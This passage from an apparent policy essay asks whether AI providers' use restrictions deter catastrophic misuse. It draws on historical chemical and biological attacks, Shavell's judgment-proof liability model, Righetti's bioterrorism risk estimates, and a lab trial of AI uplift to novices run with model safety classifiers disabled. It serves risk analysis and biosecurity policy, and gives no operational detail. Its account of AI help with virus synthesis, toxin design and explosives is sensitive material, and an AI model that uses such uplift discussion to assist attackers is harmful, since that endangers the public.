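The disagreement over whether the typical perpetrator is a state weapons programme or a lone attacker with a home laboratory matters a great deal for biosecurity. It matters less for use restrictions, because the threat of a lawsuit from a software company seems unlikely to deter either one.

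### Past attempts at mass harm

The best-known attempts took place before anyone could have used a chatbot, so we can only ask whether the people behind them would have considered a similar contract term on some other tool.

Aum Shinrikyo, an apocalyptic Japanese cult, had tens of thousands of followers and recruited trained scientists. In March 1995 it released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway and killed 13 people. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) cites an estimate that the cult spent about $60 million on weapons of mass destruction, out of a fortune of between $500 million and $2 billion. Unlike most terrorists, Aum had large assets that a court could seize. It risked those assets and its leaders' freedom anyway, so the threat of a supplier suing for breach of contract would not have deterred it.

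In autumn 2001, someone mailed letters containing anthrax to American journalists and members of Congress, killing five people. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, who researched biological weapons for the US government, had acted alone. If so, the law against murder did not deter a man with legitimate access to secure laboratories, and a contractual restriction would hardly have done so either. But a contract might have influenced how closely his employer supervised its staff.

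Peter Bergen's review of this history in CTC Sentinel (2026), a terrorism journal published at West Point, also covers the Islamic State. The group had some 30,000 fighters and at one point controlled more people than live in New York City, but it produced only chlorine devices and fairly weak mustard gas. Bergen also describes several other militants who tried to make the poison ricin, none of whom managed to use it. The Islamic State was already at war with several armies and had no reason to worry about a lawsuit, and the ricin plotters were already risking prison.

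States have had far more success in developing such weapons. Righetti cites estimates that the Soviet Union spent about $35 billion on biological weapons and the United States about $700 million. Rhodesia's chemical and biological programme killed hundreds of African nationalists in the 1970s. The Soviet Union continued its programme after joining the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans these weapons. A licence won't deter a government that secretly breaks a treaty with other governments.

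Money and expertise were not enough for most of these actors. By Righetti's figures, Aum spent about twice as much as South Africa spent on its bioweapons programme. Attackers also have easier ways to kill. CTC Sentinel notes that Omar Mateen, who had no training from a terrorist group, shot 49 people dead at an Orlando nightclub in 2016, about ten times as many as the anthrax letters killed. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* describes terrorist groups as often conservative, preferring cheap, reliable methods because a failure can destroy them.

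AI does not obviously change that preference. Second Thoughts' *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* argues that the planning help AI gives would-be bioterrorists also makes bombs and cyberattacks easier. So far, attackers seem to use it for conventional weapons. According to CTC Sentinel, the researcher Antonia Juelich interviewed 27 former members of the Nigerian group Boko Haram and found they had used AI to plan attacks and design explosives. Police described the January 2025 bombing of a Tesla Cybertruck in Las Vegas as the first known case of someone using ChatGPT to build an explosive device (Breaking Defense, 2026).

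Like the suppliers' threat reports, these cases leave out anyone who abandoned a similar plan. But those people were more likely to have been deterred by the fear of prison or failure than by the much lighter penalties in a contract.

### When the harm exceeds what the attacker owns

Contract law deters people mainly through the threat of losing money, and that threat stops growing once the harm exceeds what they own. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000 who causes an accident and is liable for $100,000. Nobody can collect the other $70,000, so the person treats the liability as if it were $30,000.

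Shavell's model shows what this does to safety. Suppose an accident would cause losses of L, and spending x on precautions reduces its probability to q(x). Society does best if the injurer chooses the x that minimises

x + q(x) × L

But an injurer who owns only y, where y is less than L, and who must pay for any accident, will minimise

x + q(x) × y

(This assumes that the injurer is neutral about risk.) As y falls, the injurer spends less on precautions, and if y is low enough it takes none.

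The same limit applies to S in the p × S test. An attacker who owns $30,000 and estimates a 10 percent chance of losing it faces an expected penalty of $3,000, whether the attack would kill one person or a million.

Most companies could not pay the damages from a catastrophe either. Righetti equates 12,000 deaths with roughly $100 billion of damage, and his report counts an outbreak as an epidemic if it kills more than 10,000 people. At that rate, 10,000 deaths would cost about $83 billion. A biotechnology company worth $1 billion could pay just over 1 percent of that. Its owners may still care about losing the whole company, but that threat gives them no more reason to prevent a pandemic than to prevent a $1 billion accident.

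Shavell was writing about accidents, and people who plan to kill are harder to deter. Someone who expects to die in the attack has no use for the $30,000, so S falls to zero. For members of an apocalyptic group, ruin might even be part of the appeal. Shavell suggests criminal penalties, notably prison, for people whose assets are too small for liability to make them careful. Prison can help deter a poor person who wants to stay free, but not a suicide attacker.

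### How AI could widen the pool

Few people can make a dangerous virus today; Righetti's central estimate is about 89,000 worldwide. He also considers a scenario in which future AI systems can help plan an attack and can teach laboratory skills well enough for an extra 10 percent of science graduates to synthesise a virus as complex as influenza. Without new safeguards, he estimates that the number of capable people would then rise to about 981,000.

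He then estimates the annual chance that a "lone wolf", meaning one to five people acting without direction from a state or terrorist organisation, would cause an epidemic. It rises from 0.15 percent to about 1 percent, though his range for the second figure is 0.15 to 13 percent. Six specialists and five forecasters with strong records reviewed the model, and their median estimates were somewhat lower, at 0.1 and 0.6 percent.

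These figures depend heavily on how many capable people would try. Righetti estimates that about 0.3 per million biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience would do so each year, and that the rate is lower for everyone else. So nearly all of the 981,000, like Pogarsky's acute conformists, would do no harm with or without a use restriction. To have any effect, a restriction would have to change the mind of one of the very few others.

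In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI can teach laboratory skills. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and gave them 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory in Massachusetts. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the best models then available from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers turned off. The other 76 had the internet without AI. Participants worked on separate tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a type of virus common in gene therapy.

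Only four people with AI (5.2 percent) and five without it (6.6 percent) completed the three core tasks, a difference well within chance. More people with AI succeeded at growing cells (68.8 percent, compared with 55.3 percent without it), but this too could be chance. People with AI also tended to get further through the procedures before failing. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance, and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

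Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. This makes sense if the hard part is handling cells and equipment, which a video can show. The models also often suggested the wrong genetic sequences and materials, and novices may not have known enough to notice the errors.

The trial is weaker evidence of safety than its headline result suggests. The researchers had expected 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the AI group to finish the core tasks. Because so few did, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. Its margin of error also includes a rise of about ten percentage points, the improvement that Righetti, who also worked on the trial, assumes in his scenario.

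The tasks were easier than a real attack in some ways, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and did not ask anyone to combine the steps. But the models date from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst case for later models. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Sam Altman of OpenAI warned in June 2026 that some systems now outperform PhD virologists on questions about laboratory procedures, CTC Sentinel reports. The trial found a gap between answering such questions and doing the laboratory work, and nobody has shown how much of that gap the newer models have closed.

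Trained people may gain more from AI than novices do, since they can recognise a bad answer and already know how to do the laboratory work. In August 2026, Stanford scientists announced that they had used AI to design and make 16 new viruses. None of them causes disease, and some could be used against harmful bacteria. In 2022, researchers at a drug company had an AI model search for toxic chemicals instead of safe ones, and it generated thousands of candidates within hours. Many of these might be impossible to make or might not work, so having the list is still far from having a weapon.

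Much less is public about other kinds of weapon. In *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap* (2026), Rebecca Hersman and Cassidy Nelson (who also co-wrote the risk-chain model) complain that some AI companies publish tests of whether their models could help cause a pandemic, but not of whether they could help with chemical or improvised explosive attacks. They also argue that focusing on a lone virus-maker leaves states and terrorist groups under-examined. If they are right, the published evidence on novices covers only part of the danger.

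### Fewer incidents, nearly the same risk

In an example with invented numbers, 1,000 people are about to misuse a model, and ten of them are capable of mass harm. Each of the ten has a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and each of the other 990 has a one-in-a-million chance. The model's terms deter 300 careless people and none of the ten.

The number of incidents falls 30 percent, from 1,000 to 700, but the expected number of catastrophes falls only about 0.3 percent, from 0.10099 to 0.10069. A developer that judged its terms by the number of incidents would think them very successful, even though they had barely reduced the risk of a catastrophe.

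The ratio of ten in 1,000 has some empirical basis. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* cites research suggesting that chemical and biological attacks become about three times rarer with each tenfold increase in casualties. If that pattern holds, about ten of every 1,000 attacks with at least one casualty would have 10,000 or more. But this extrapolates from mostly small attacks, and many of those who misuse AI would never physically attack anyone.

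The result changes if the terms reach even one of the ten, or if the other 990 become more dangerous.

| Assumption | Fall in incidents | Fall in catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Terms deter 300 careless people | 30% | 0.3% |
| They also deter one of the ten | 30.1% | 10% |
| They also deter five of the ten | 30.5% | 50% |
| They deter only the 300, but AI raises the chance for each of the 990 to one in 10,000 | 30% | 15% |

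Deterring one of the ten reduces catastrophic risk by more than 30 times as much as deterring all 300 careless people. A count of breaches would not show this, because deterring that one person lowers the count by only one.

The terms do more good in the last row because ordinary misusers are much more dangerous there, but even with the terms in effect, the remaining risk is about 70 percent higher than in the first row. The last row is also based on the assumption that the careless are as dangerous as the other 690, which is unlikely because carelessness is a poor predictor of who would deliberately commit mass murder.

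Fewer careless breaches could help indirectly by making the dangerous users easier to find. Suppose the supplier of a hosted model can investigate 100 suspicious users, chosen at random, and stop any who are dangerous. Among 1,000 misusers, it would catch one of the ten dangerous ones on average. If the terms cut the number of misusers to 700, it would catch 1.4, and catastrophic risk would be about 5 percent lower than without the terms. The reduction would come from having fewer harmless cases to search through, since the terms would not have deterred any of the ten.

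Hersman and Nelson warn that someone who explores a chemical or explosive attack with AI today may be rehearsing for a biological one. The threat of a ban could also do harm if it persuades such a person to move to an open-weight model, because the supplier would lose its chance to notice the rehearsal.

### Lawful organisations, insiders and suppliers

The ten capable actors could include respectable laboratories as well as terrorists and secret state programmes. A laboratory could cause a disaster through recklessness, or one of its employees could attack from inside. An attacker may also need to buy something from an ordinary company. Universities and companies often follow contracts, at least when someone is responsible for reading them, so use restrictions might reduce catastrophic risk by changing what these organisations do.

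Laboratories have released dangerous pathogens by accident. Righetti lists the 1979 anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk in the Soviet Union, a suspected escape of foot-and-mouth disease in Britain in 2007, and possibly the influenza that spread internationally in 1977. Accidents are not deliberate misuse, but a developer could still forbid using its model for risky experiments that a safety committee had not approved. A university that depended on the model would have a reason to comply.

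Shavell's analysis suggests that a rule making a laboratory liable only when it has failed to take required precautions could work even on a laboratory that could never pay for a disaster. Suppose a laboratory owns $150 million, faces a 1 percent chance of a $10 billion accident, and could halve that chance by spending $1 million on precautions. If it must pay for any accident, the precautions reduce its expected losses by only $750,000, because it can lose only what it owns, so it doesn't take them. If it is liable only when it has failed to take them, they save it the full $1.5 million in expected losses, so it takes them. A contract could also set out the required precautions.

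This example assumes that the laboratory expects to pay if something goes wrong. If it thought there was only a 5 percent chance that anyone would trace the accident to it and win a claim, the precautions would save it $75,000. Scientists still disagree about whether COVID-19 escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan, so even the source of a pandemic may not be identified. Losing access to a hosted model is a more believable threat, because the supplier could withdraw access over a missing safety approval before any accident happened.

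Montague's argument counts against this version of the reply. He holds that well-meaning or careless organisations could not produce the worst biological agents, because that would take deliberate design and extensive testing. If he is right, contracts with laboratories would not reduce the most extreme risks. But he considers only global catastrophes and is mainly concerned with new organisms. An accident with a known pathogen could kill a great many people without causing a global catastrophe.

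Insiders are harder to deter by contract. If the FBI is right, the anthrax letters came from someone inside an institution that had strong reasons to follow the rules, and the institution's compliance did not stop him. The threat of losing access could still give such an institution a reason to watch its staff, even if it would not deter the attacker. A contract might require the institution to log what staff ask a model and have a colleague review sensitive work.

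Research institutes could probably do more to prevent misuse. *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research* describes a Swiss project with participants from more than 30 academic institutes, only one of which reported having specific guidelines for responsible behaviour. Participants said their strict safety measures already did much of what such guidelines would do. One had turned down an international collaboration because of the risk of misuse. A contract term could encourage that kind of decision, although this scientist apparently made it without one.

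Suppliers are probably the most promising of these routes. Many companies that make DNA to order check for dangerous sequences, but Righetti notes that some do not. An AI developer could require these companies to screen orders as a condition of using its models. The attacker's indifference to contracts would then matter less, because the requirement would apply to a supplier the attacker needs. That supplier has a name, customers and assets to lose, and would save only the cost of the checks by refusing. Shavell similarly suggests extending liability to people who have money at stake and can control what the injurer does.

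It is unclear how much an AI developer would add by requiring screening in its contracts. Some companies already screen without such a term. Companies that don't screen may be the most willing to switch to an unrestricted model, and a law requiring screening would cover them whichever model they used.
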